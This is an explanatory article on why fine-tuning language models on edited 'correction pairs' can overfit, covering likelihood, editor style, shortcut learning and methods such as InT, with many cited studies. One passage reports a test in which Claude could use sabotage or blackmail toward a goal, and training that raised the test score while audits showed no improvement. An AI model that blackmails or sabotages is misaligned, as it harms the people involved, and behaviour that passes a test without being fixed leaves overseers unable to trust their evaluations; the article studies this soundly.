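# Why training on corrected outputs can overfit a language model

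## What correction pairs are and what they are compared with

A large language model gets most of its ability from a long first round of training, in which it learns to predict the text of existing documents piece by piece. Developers then adjust its behaviour in shorter rounds called post-training. They often do this by collecting answers in which a model went wrong, editing them into good ones, and training on the result. Each example then targets a fault that someone has seen. But an edited answer is part first draft and part repair, and a model can get better at producing such text without getting better at answering users' questions.

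D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, print a real case. The prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, got the count wrong. GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model from OpenAI, then revised the answer. These are the faulty phrase and its replacement, with the words that differ in bold:

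- Original: "**only 2** out of 5 restaurants in the table"
- Corrected: "**the city for 3** out of **the** 5 restaurants **listed** in the table"

Only one of the changes in bold, from 2 to 3, corrects a mistake. The rest of the revision has more changes that correct nothing. It adds a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and it drops the closing question to the user. The verdict is the same in both versions ("Highly Relevant"), and the original already had the correct number of Paris restaurants in the point after the mistake.

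A *correction pair* is a prompt, an original answer, and an edited version of that answer. The *edit site* is where the two answers differ, which may be in several places, and the *editor* is the person or model that makes the changes.

### The recipe and its editors

To make a correction pair, developers sample an answer from a model, find the fault and edit the answer. They can then train on the pair in different ways. They can train the model to give the corrected answer straight away, leaving the original out of the training data. They can keep both answers and train the model to favour the corrected one. Or they can show the model the original answer and train it to write the correction.

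The recipe became well known through *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a model edits its own answers. The team wanted to make an assistant less harmful without paying people to label harmful answers. They gave a helpful but unguarded model prompts written to bait it, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model complied. They then asked it to criticise its answer under one of 16 written principles and to rewrite the answer in response. In the wifi example, the rewritten answer advised against the break-in and mentioned the legal risk. The team repeated this process four times for each of 182,831 prompts, discarded the criticisms and instructions, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions from every round. For this they used an earlier version with no assistant training, rather than the model that had written the revisions. They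 reported that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the revisions were generally less harmful anyway.

Others have since used the same sequence of harmful answer, critique, revision and fine-tuning at small scale, on Llama 3-8B (*Constitution or Collapse?*, 2025). Anthropic still has a model rewrite its own answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a set of conversations in which Claude, the company's model, advises users on ethical dilemmas. In the last step, Claude rereads each conversation alongside the relevant part of a document about its intended character and rewrites the reply to fit. When the researchers left that step out, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of staged tests, about nineteen times the rate with the step included.

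In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes having annotators compare two answers, pick the better one, and, for some prompts, improve it by hand or by giving the model feedback and asking it to try again. The edited answer ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one. The "original" in such a pair had already won a comparison, so the edit improves an answer that was already decent. For tool use, annotators edited a message only when both candidates had major problems, and the conversation then continued from the edited message. Meta also had the model fix its own programs by including the error output from failed checks in the prompt. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

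For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had one group of annotators write feedback on answers and a separate group edit the answers to match it. The team left out answers that most raters had found perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to improve, and those rated not helpful, which would have needed rewriting from scratch. The remaining 14,461 answers came from the middle of the range, so correction data of this kind leaves out both the model's best and worst answers.

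The restaurant example belongs to the remaining variant, in which a stronger model edits a weaker model's answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their version CLAIR and ask the stronger model to make small changes.

### The vocabulary of training

Language models process and generate text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the answer so far. The *likelihood* of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

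Likelihoods of long texts are tiny numbers, so researchers work with the *negative log-likelihood*, or NLL:

NLL = −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token of the answer, p₂ to the second given the first, and so on. A higher NLL means a more surprising text. As an invented example, suppose the model gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.05 as the restaurant count. With natural logarithms, the wrong token, "2", has an NLL of 0.36 and the right one, "3", has an NLL of 3.0. If the other 200 tokens have an NLL of 0.3 each, replacing the wrong token with the right one raises the average per token only from 0.30 to 0.31. An answer can therefore have an ordinary average NLL and still contain a token that the model would rarely have written.

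*KL divergence* compares two whole distributions, where NLL scores a single text:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all possible answers y, weighted by P(y). It is zero when the two distributions are the same. In post-training, P is usually the policy and Q is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before training began. The divergence then grows quickly if the policy puts a lot of probability on answers to which the reference model gave almost none. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that people call the KL divergence a distance although it doesn't meet the mathematical definition of one.

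Two training methods recur in the literature on correction. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token, by lowering their NLL. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It raises the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. A correction pair becomes a preference pair when the corrected answer is used as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

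Most preference pairs are made without correcting an answer, and these are the natural comparison for correction pairs. Typically, the policy answers the same prompt twice and a human or machine judge picks the better answer. The two answers may also come from other models. Alternatively, a stronger model may write the chosen answer from scratch without seeing the original. Comparing correction pairs with this last kind separates the benefit of editing from the benefit of a better author.

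People describe such data as *on-policy* or *off-policy*, but the meanings of these terms vary. In the strict sense, as Lambert explains, on-policy data comes from the model in its current state. Researchers on preference training also use the term for answers that the same model gave before training started. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also sorts methods by where the text came from. That criterion fits correction pairs badly because a corrected answer can have two origins. A sentence may come from the policy up to the edit site and from another source after it. Likelihood is a more useful test, so here on-policy means an answer that the policy would readily produce, and off-policy means one that it would rarely or never produce. An original answer sampled from the policy is on-policy, while its corrected version can fall anywhere between the two.

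### Three ways to be far from natural

People usually criticize corrected data for being "off-distribution", meaning unlike what the model receives or produces in ordinary use. The term covers three different distances, and reducing one may do nothing to reduce the others.

NLL measures the distance from the corrected answer to the policy's own answers. A stronger editor or a human editor adds facts and phrasing that the policy would not have produced. Some distance remains even when the model edits its own answers. In *Constitutional AI*, the model wrote its revisions just after reading a criticism and an instruction to rewrite. Training removes both from the context and teaches the model to give the revision as its first answer, although it originally answered differently. Zhao and colleagues also describe how training on other people's text teaches the model to continue from someone else's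 words, whereas in use it must continue from its own.

Transfer from the errors a model practised correcting to the errors it makes after training matters most when the model is learning to repair. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a fixed collection of first attempts at mathematics problems, paired with corrections. As training went on, the model corrected more of the initial model's first attempts but got substantially worse at correcting its own new ones. Training had changed the model's first attempts, so they no longer matched those in the collection. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses the same mismatch to interpret results on repairing programs that fail their tests.

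**From the training prompts to real use.** Developers tend to collect corrections where they have caught a model failing, so the training prompts cluster around those failures. Kutasov and colleagues had a test in which Claude could use sabotage or blackmail to reach a goal, and they trained it to behave well in tens of thousands of invented scenarios with a similar structure. Its score improved on the test but not on separate audits, which covered other situations. They regard this as risky because the test can no longer reveal a problem that is still there.

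These distances can vary independently. The HelpSteer3 prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots. The answers to be corrected came from Mistral, Gemma, Phi and several other model families, chosen for variety, but the editing system that Wang and colleagues built on the data used Llama 3 models, so it was trained to correct other models' errors. In *Constitutional AI*, a close relative of the trained model made the mistakes and wrote the corrections, but the prompts were deliberate provocations that few ordinary users would send. Meta mostly ran DPO on the newest comparisons, which came from the best models of the previous round. That keeps answers and errors close to the current policy but doesn't by itself bring the prompts closer to real use.

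Some distance between the corrected answers and the policy's own is useful, because the policy would learn little if it already gave every corrected answer readily. Prompts that differ from the test can also be useful. Kutasov and colleagues' ethical advice conversations looked much less like their test than the invented scenarios did, but the model trained on the conversations did better on the broader assessment.

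### What counts as overfitting

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it memorises its training examples, so its score on them rises while its score on held-out examples of the same task falls. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimization, where the model really does improve at what is being measured, but the measure is a poor proxy for what people wanted.

The textbook sense of overfitting is too narrow for corrected data. Here it means improvement on the correction data, or on data built like it, that does not carry over to natural prompts and outputs. If a developer sets aside a tenth of the correction pairs for testing, those pairs have the same editor, source of errors and kind of prompt as the rest, so a model can do well on them for the same wrong reasons. Kumar and colleagues found that their model's correction rate on the fixed first attempts also rose for validation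 problems, which were not in the training set, so an ordinary held-out check would have missed the overfitting.

Two other failures can look like overfitting. In one, the model does not learn the correction at all. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to edit answers, a substantial fraction of its edits were copies of the original. They suspect the model copied because human editors leave most of the early tokens unchanged, so copying already gives a low loss on most of the text. Such a model has not overfitted in the sense used here, because it never acquired the skill even on the training data.

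The other failure is damage to abilities unrelated to the correction. A model might stop giving harmful advice on both natural and training prompts, but become worse at ordinary requests. Bai and colleagues guarded against this by mixing in ordinary helpful answers, two for each of 135,296 prompts. This protects the model's existing abilities, but doesn't ensure that the correction will carry over to prompts unlike those in the training set.

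## How editing a bad answer biases the data

Correction data differs from a model's ordinary output in four ways. The prompts tend to be ones the model failed on. The corrected answers all have some of the editor's wording, length and tone. Each answer starts with the model's text and continues with a repair by an editor who already knew what was wrong. The same few kinds of edit recur throughout the dataset. Developers want the model to learn the repair, but it can learn any regularity in the data, including these.

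### Prompts selected for failure

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 everyday questions and 100 questions about tax law, and gets 20 of the everyday questions and 50 of the tax questions wrong. If a developer trains it on a correction of every failure, tax law makes up 9% of the questions but 71% of the training data. The data omits the 980 everyday questions that the chatbot answered well, so nothing in it shows that those answers were fine. If most of the corrections add a warning to see an accountant, the model may start adding that warning where nobody needs it.

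Selecting for failure also ties the data to one model. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) points out that an earlier dataset, which people built by looking for a model's mistakes, is adversarial towards that model in particular. Once training has changed the model, it may fail on different inputs.

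Developers can avoid this bias by having every answer revised, whatever its quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did this for 32,000 prompts drawn uniformly from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset that covers many topics. But some of those answers will have had little wrong with them, and an editor who must improve a sound answer can only restyle it or add to it.

### The editor's style comes with the repair

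GPT-4-turbo's revision of the restaurant answer is about a fifth longer than the original and ends by calling the example "notably pertinent". This is partly because the instructions asked for more clarity and engagement as well as correctness. But other models also use "notably" often when they edit. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three open models edit 1,000 human-written documents in many different ways and analysed about 273,000 of the results. "Notably" was 27.1 times as frequent in the edited texts as in human writing, "consequently" 20.6 times and "additionally" 6.1 times, while "hence" was only about a sixth as frequent.

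Telling the editor to change nothing else does not reliably prevent this. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and leave the rest alone, but it corrected typos anyway. To measure the effect, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite every review to switch whether it began with a vowel. The first letter should barely affect a review's score, but one review with typos went from −7.6 to −5.6 because the rewrite also fixed the spelling. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore made it look as if the reward model gave reviews lower scores for beginning with a vowel.

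Reber and colleagues removed the bias by having GPT-4o rewrite each review a second time, back to the original attribute, and comparing the two rewrites, which both had clean spelling. A developer could try something similar with correction pairs by having the editor also rewrite the original answer with the mistake left in. Both answers would then have the editor's style, but the bad one would no longer be the policy's own text. Models may also be bad at writing flawed answers on purpose. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a model spoil good answers instead of repairing bad ones. The model's repairs scored 0.88 for similarity in meaning to real good answers, while its spoiled answers scored only 0.73 for similarity to real bad ones.

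Human editors tend to make a model's answer less like model writing, while model editors make it more so. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren et al., 2026) presents a detector that estimates, for each word, whether a model has edited it and how heavily. The detector was trained on human writing that models had edited, then tested on model-written text that had been edited again, which is closer to a correction pair. Its overall score for model editing rose on average when Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o edited the text, under each of three editing prompts. The score fell in 97% of cases when professional writers edited the text, and in about two thirds of cases in another set edited by human experts. With either kind of editor, the original and corrected answers differ in style as well as in correctness.

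### Two authors in one answer

The restaurant revision keeps wording that fits the corrected count less well. The original said that the example was "quite specific" because it matched "only 2" of the 5 restaurants. GPT-4-turbo corrected the count to 3 but kept "quite specific", although matching 3 of the 5 is weaker support for that claim than matching 2. The revision therefore combines an opening that one model wrote to lead to a count of 2 with another model's correction to 3.

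Editors often have more information than the policy did. Jiang and colleagues gave their editor a good answer to the same prompt, which for mathematics and question answering was the reference solution. The edited answer can then contain a step that nothing in its opening leads up to, and the policy is trained to produce that step at that point without access to the reference.

Detectors can often identify the edited parts of a text. In human writing edited by models, MixDetect ranks a random edited word above a random unedited one 88.5% of the time, using only the edited text. For model writing edited by professionals, Bao and colleagues compared the detector's scores before and after the edit, which requires both versions of the text. The score fell by 0.31 on average in the edited regions and by 0.11 in the unchanged ones.

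The original author of an edited answer can also remain recognisable. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time on new texts. They report that the identifying patterns persist when another model rewrites, translates or summarises the text. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) suggests that this depends on how heavy the rewriting is. Its word-based classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage with 98.7% accuracy on the original text, 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. An editor who makes small corrections leaves most of the original words in place, so they should still identify the author.

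The policy's own probabilities can also reveal an edit, but average likelihood can hide it, as with the restaurant count. The average can hide ten edited tokens as well as one. Take an invented corrected answer of 200 tokens. The policy gives 190 of them a probability of 0.9 and the 10 edited tokens a probability of 0.01. With natural logarithms, the NLL is:

- Unedited tokens: 190 × 0.105 = 20
- Edited tokens: 10 × 4.605 = 46
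- Whole answer: 66, or 0.33 per token

The edits are 5% of the tokens but account for about 70% of the NLL. They make this answer about 3 × 10¹⁹ times less likely than it would be if those ten tokens also had a probability of 0.9. The average NLL of 0.33 still looks ordinary, because an answer with no surprising words, in which every token had a probability of 0.72, would have the same average. A developer who discards answers with a high average NLL would probably keep this one.

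Real edits are less uniform than this. Jiang and colleagues examined the stretches of text where the original and corrected answers differ. In the original answers, the first token of such a stretch was typically improbable, while the tokens after it were much more probable because they followed naturally from it. The researchers did not find the same pattern in the corrected answers. Even an average over only the differing tokens can therefore hide the token where the answer went wrong.

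### Recurring edits and shortcuts

A developer usually has one editor apply the same instructions to thousands of answers, so the edits are similar. Bao and colleagues ran their detector on an existing collection of human texts, each edited separately with nine commands from the writing tool Grammarly. By the detector's estimate, "Make it more detailed" affected an especially large share of the words, while "Paraphrase it" affected fewer words but changed them more. A dataset edited with only one of these commands would show that command's pattern throughout.

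This makes *shortcut learning* possible. A model takes a shortcut when it learns an incidental feature that accompanies the right answers in training, instead of learning what makes them right. Suppose every corrected answer about tax cites the right rule and also contains the word "notably", while no original does either. A model trained to favour corrected answers over originals can separate them perfectly by that word, which is easier to learn than tax law. If the model is trained only to imitate the corrected answers, it learns to write "notably" whether or not it learns the rule. Testing on held-out pairs from the same editor would not reveal the shortcut, because those corrected answers contain the word too.

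Edited text does not always have such a mark. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell original film reviews from versions that people had edited. It was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For edits to single sentences, its accuracy was within about three percentage points of always choosing the more common class. A detector's success shows that a mark exists, but a language model trained on the same text may or may not come to rely on it.

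### Minimal edits as training data for classifiers

Kaushik and colleagues had made those edited reviews to remove shortcuts. Classifiers at the time often relied on words that merely tended to accompany a label, such as "romantic" in positive film reviews and "horror" in negative ones. The team paid people to make negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative, changing only what was necessary. The result is called *counterfactually augmented data*. A word the editors leave alone appears in both a positive and a negative version of the same review, so it no longer predicts the label.

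A simple word-counting classifier did rely on these shortcuts. Trained on 1,700 original reviews, it classified 80% of new original reviews correctly, but only 51% of edited ones. Training on both original and edited reviews improved accuracy, including on other kinds of text. With 3,400 training examples, half of them edited, BERT classified 85.1% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 80.0% when all 3,400 were unedited. It also gained about four percentage points on tweets and on Yelp reviews.

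The method did less well on natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 8,300 examples, about 1,700 of them original and the rest edited versions of those. They compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 unedited examples and tested both models on sentences from other sources. The model trained on edited data did no better than the one trained on unedited data, although it beat a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The edited data had about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, against 60,200 in the unedited data, because each edit repeats most of an existing sentence.

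Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the poor result to what the editors left unchanged. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. The second says that "the two children near the lady are eating something", and the editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it false. But if editors only ever change verbs, each number appears equally often in true and false sentences, so a model learns to ignore numbers as if they were irrelevant. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that editing too few of the relevant features can give larger errors than using no edited data.

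They then sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edited ones. The baseline was the same amount of unedited data. The columns give accuracy, in per cent, on three types of edit:

| Training data | Words inserted | Words replaced | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Words inserted | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
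| Words replaced | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |
| Short phrases replaced | 76.4 | 77.1 | 66.8 |

A model trained on insertions became better at insertions and much worse at negation. It had overfit to the edit, and testing it only on more insertions would have shown only the improvement. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others.

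The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. In the original data, sentences containing "not" or "no" were mostly contradictions, and the human editors made the imbalance worse. On sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% with edited data. Huang and colleagues likewise found that edited data made their model worse on a test of misleading negation.

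These results are several years old and come from small models that choose a label, whereas a language model writes the whole answer, so the effects may not be the same size. Using a better underlying model does not seem to fix the method, though. In Joshi and He's tests on text from other sources, BERT did about as well when trained on edited data as on unedited data (60.2% against 59.7%), but the stronger RoBERTa did worse (70.0% against 73.8%).

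### Small edits or large ones

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue for small edits in correction pairs, because two answers that differ in only a few places have fewer irrelevant differences that a model could learn. Their method produced pairs with more words in common than the other methods they tried.

Small edits are also harder to detect, so they probably leave less of the editor's style behind. When Shan and colleagues ran an existing detector, EditLens, on their edited documents, it caught 46.8% of those with at most 20% of the text changed and 98.9% of those with 60–80% changed. The detector in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) instead uses a language model's internal activity, and its scores also rise with the amount of editing.

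A small edit can teach a model only about the part of the answer it changes. If every correction in a dataset fixes a number, the differences between the original and corrected answers contain no information about tone, structure or what to leave out. Some answers also need more than a small edit. For example, a proof that starts from the wrong idea has to be replaced, but an editor told to change as little as possible may change only the last line.

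Moderate edits may work best. Jiang and colleagues sorted 60,000 ordinary preference pairs into six equal groups by how much the two answers differed, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each group. They measured how often a judge model rated each trained model's answers above those of a reference model, after adjusting for length. The rate was 7.7% for the most similar pairs, peaked at 10.5% in the third group, and fell to 7.9% for the most different. They repeated the experiment with chosen answers made by editing the rejected ones. The rate rose in all six groups, but the most similar pairs again did worse (10.8%) than pairs with moderately larger edits (14.3% in the fourth group). The groups also contain different prompts, so the size of the difference may not be the only cause.

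Earlier research on classifiers had moved in this direction. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews, which made larger and more varied changes but still resembled the originals. In some settings, sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on minimal edits people had made by hand. Joshi and He kept the edits small but varied their type. With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, their model did better on text from other sources as they included more types of edit.

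## Training the model to imitate corrected answers

The simplest way to use a correction pair is to drop the original answer and fine-tune the model on the corrected one. The training text then doesn't show which words were changed. SFT applies the same loss to the changed words and to the words around them, and how much each token changes the model depends on the probability the model already assigned it.

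### How hard each token pulls

SFT lowers the NLL of the corrected answer, which is the sum of −log p over its tokens. To produce each probability p, the model first gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z(v), called a *logit*. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, so that they add up to one. For the token that the corrected answer has at some position, the loss is therefore:

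−log p = −z(target) + log Σ exp z(v)

Training moves each logit against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that logit. For the target's logit, the first term of the loss contributes −1 to the gradient and the second contributes the target's probability p, so the gradient is p − 1. For every other token's logit, the gradient is that token's probability. A training step therefore raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

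The upward pull on a target token is 0.99 when its probability is 0.01 and 0.10 when its probability is 0.9, so the pull is about ten times as strong on the unlikely token. In the invented 200-token answer, the ten edited tokens are only 5% of the text but supply about a third of the total pull.

The other two thirds come from tokens that nobody edited. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that easy tokens can outweigh hard ones in this way because there are so many more of them. But later in training, once the unedited tokens in the example reach a probability of 0.99, their combined pull has fallen from 19 to 1.9, while any edited token that is still unlikely pulls as hard as before.

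The pull on the target is the same whether the model favored one other token or spread its probability over many, but the effect on those rival tokens differs. If one rival has a probability of 0.95, training pushes it down hard. If 99 rivals have 0.01 each, training barely moves any of them. *Entropy*, the average of −log p over the model's own predictions, measures this spread and is low when one token dominates. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call an unlikely target at a point of low entropy a "confident conflict". Their example is a model that confidently predicts "ball" when the label is "truncated icosahedron". A correction that reverses a confident mistake is also a confident conflict.

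*InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training favours those that earn a reward. The paper shows that SFT is equivalent to giving a reward of 1/p for reproducing the given answer exactly, where p is the model's probability of producing that answer, and nothing for any other answer. An answer with a probability of 0.01 earns a reward of 100, and one with a probability of 0.9 earns about 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers would give these two answers the same reward if both were right.

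### Memorization, entropy and forgetting

The gradient reaches zero only when p = 1, so SFT keeps pushing the probability of every token in the corrected answer towards 1. Most questions have many good answers, and even an ideal expert would seldom give any particular one. Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that this training therefore fits the model to the sampled answers rather than to the expert's distribution over answers.

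Suppose a developer trains a model for ten passes over 500 corrected answers. Each pass raises the probability of the same edited tokens, and few other examples counteract this. The model can lower its loss either by learning the rule behind the edits or by memorizing which words follow which prompt. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work on memorization to argue that models tend to memorize answers that are hard to fit, and so generalise less well from them.

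Stopping training early can leave the model's probability split between its habitual word and the corrected one. Suppose the model starts by giving the habitual word a probability of 0.98 and the corrected word 0.02, for an entropy of 0.10. The entropy rises to 0.69 when both words are at 0.5, and returns to 0.10 only once the corrected word reaches 0.98. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *InT* that text very unlike the model's own makes poor training material at any length of training, because a short run leaves the model's answers too random and a long one distorts its existing reasoning habits.

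Forgetting happens because the same parameters produce all of a model's answers, so a large change made for one token affects others. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions from a much larger model. Its average score rose from 68.3 to 69.4 on mathematics tests but fell from 81.1 to 76.5 on general tests. In a pilot experiment, they excluded from the loss all tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the forgetting, so a small minority of tokens had caused most of it.

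### Replacing only the first wrong step

If unlikely tokens do the damage, one remedy is to keep as much of the policy's own text as possible. Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems that it had failed dozens of times. They call the method Intervention Training, or InT:

1. The model attempts a problem and gets it wrong.
2. It reads its attempt next to a correct reference solution, checks each step and identifies the first error.
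3. It writes one new step, the *intervention*, to replace the wrong one. The researchers discard interventions that contain the final answer.
4. The model continues from the intervention 32 times without the reference. The researchers keep the intervention if at least one continuation succeeds.

They chose the first error because an attempt cannot succeed until that error is fixed, and later errors often follow from it.

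The interventions were tested before any training, on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. When the model continued from its original error, 0.07% of continuations reached the right answer. When it continued from the intervention, 1.56% did, about 22 times as many, and the number of problems solved at least once rose from 29 to 80. Deleting the error and letting the model choose its own next step left the success rate at 0.07%. Much of the benefit came from the reference solution, since interventions written without one led to a success rate of only 0.17%.

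The researchers then fine-tuned the model and compared choices of training text on 235 problems. The *prefix* is the model's own work before the error, and the *suffix* is a successful continuation after the intervention. Every row except the second uses only interventions that passed the check in step 4.

| Training text | Problems solved, of 235 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and intervention | 202 | 7.71% |
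| Prefix and intervention, unchecked | 196 | 5.06% |
| Intervention without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Prefix, intervention and suffix | 111 | 2.31% |

Yang and colleagues had expected the prefix to matter because fine-tuning changes how a model begins its solutions, and an intervention is useless if the model no longer reaches the point where it applies. Training on the prefix keeps the beginning stable. They attribute the harm from the suffix to the model learning one way to finish and exploring fewer others. Length may also contribute, since a suffix can be much longer than the intervention. Interventions are typically under 200 tokens, while full attempts average nearly 7,000.

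For comparison, the team also fine-tuned the model on three kinds of complete solution. The first were the model's own rewrites of its entire failed attempts, made with access to the reference solutions. The second came from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The third were the reference solutions themselves, written by people or by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The InT text had the lowest average NLL under the original model, followed by the full rewrites, the DeepSeek-R1 text and the reference solutions. The models' success at solving problems within a given number of attempts closely followed the same order. Training on the least likely text also raised the entropy of the model's predictions, while training on the InT text left it nearly unchanged.

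The researchers caution that this match between NLL and performance may not be causal. The training texts also differed in length, author and completeness. InT text is mostly the model's own prefix, which lowers the average NLL no matter how surprising the intervention is. The suffix result also suggests that likelihood is not the whole explanation. The model wrote the suffixes itself, so they should have been about as likely as the prefixes, yet adding them cut the number of solved problems by almost half.

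After fine-tuning, the team ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning on the hard problems, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives scores in per cent after both stages. IMO-AnswerBench contains problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the last column averages its score with those from three other competition tests.

| Training | Training problems | IMO-AnswerBench | Mean of four tests |
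|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 13.5 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Reference solutions first | 19.1 | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| Full rewrites first | 23.2 | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| InT first | 28.8 | 25.6 | 34.9 |

The models that started from reference solutions or full rewrites scored higher than plain reinforcement learning on the training problems but lower on the tests. They overfit in the sense used here, even when the model had rewritten its own answers. InT improved both training and test scores, but its lead over plain reinforcement learning is only about two points on IMO-AnswerBench, where the team used 40 hand-picked problems, and three points on the four tests together. Most of the rise from 11.7 to 25.6 therefore came from reinforcement learning.

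### Rewriting answers and choosing between them

InT needs a solution that divides into steps and has an identifiable first error. Other methods work on complete answers and are designed to make them more like the policy's own.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions from the model for each of about 48,000 mathematics problems, before giving it any help. If any solution was correct, they kept one as the training answer. If none was, they showed the model the reference solution, asked it to solve the problem again "in your own way", and kept a correct result if there was one. If this also failed, they trained on the reference solution. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the three cases covered 28,752, 11,620 and 7,634 problems. More than half of the training answers were therefore solutions the model had written without help or correction.

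Ordinary SFT on the reference solutions raised this model's average on five mathematics tests from 21.7% to 23.2%, and SFT on the new mixture raised it to 30.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on the reference solutions lowered the average from 15.4% to 11.4%, while SFT on the mixture raised it to 19.1%.

On problems that Qwen solved alone, replacing the reference solution with its own cut the average NLL of an answer from 184 to 83. On problems that it solved only with the reference in view, the same replacement cut the NLL from 281 to 259. Guided re-solving therefore did little to make answers more likely under the model on the problems that most resemble correction data.

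*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Text that was likely given the reference and the instruction to rewrite may be unlikely given the question alone, as with the revisions in *Constitutional AI*. The team therefore trained a separate rewriter by adding a small set of trainable parameters to the original model. The rewriter earned a reward only for rewrites with a correct final answer and sound reasoning. Passing rewrites earned more if they were likely under the original model given the question alone, and if they differed in meaning from other rewrites of the same solution. The team used the reference solution in place of any rewrite that failed the check.

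With Mistral-7B-Instruct, they compared the results on mathematics tests and on general tests:

| Training answers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| Reference solutions | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| *Mind the Gap* mixture | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 16.5 | 37.6 |

Training on the rewriter's solutions matched training on the reference solutions in mathematics and reduced the relative loss on general tests from 19% to 7%. Two smaller Llama models learned slightly less mathematics from the rewriter's solutions than from the reference solutions, but again forgot much less. Part of the rewriter's advantage may come from extra data, since the team trained it on another 50,000 problems.

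They also removed parts of the reward one at a time, using Llama-3.2-3B. Without the reward for likelihood, the general score after fine-tuning fell from 43.1 to 39.4, while the mathematics score fell only from 21.1 to 20.7. In this experiment, rewarding likely answers helped preserve general abilities more than it helped the model learn mathematics.

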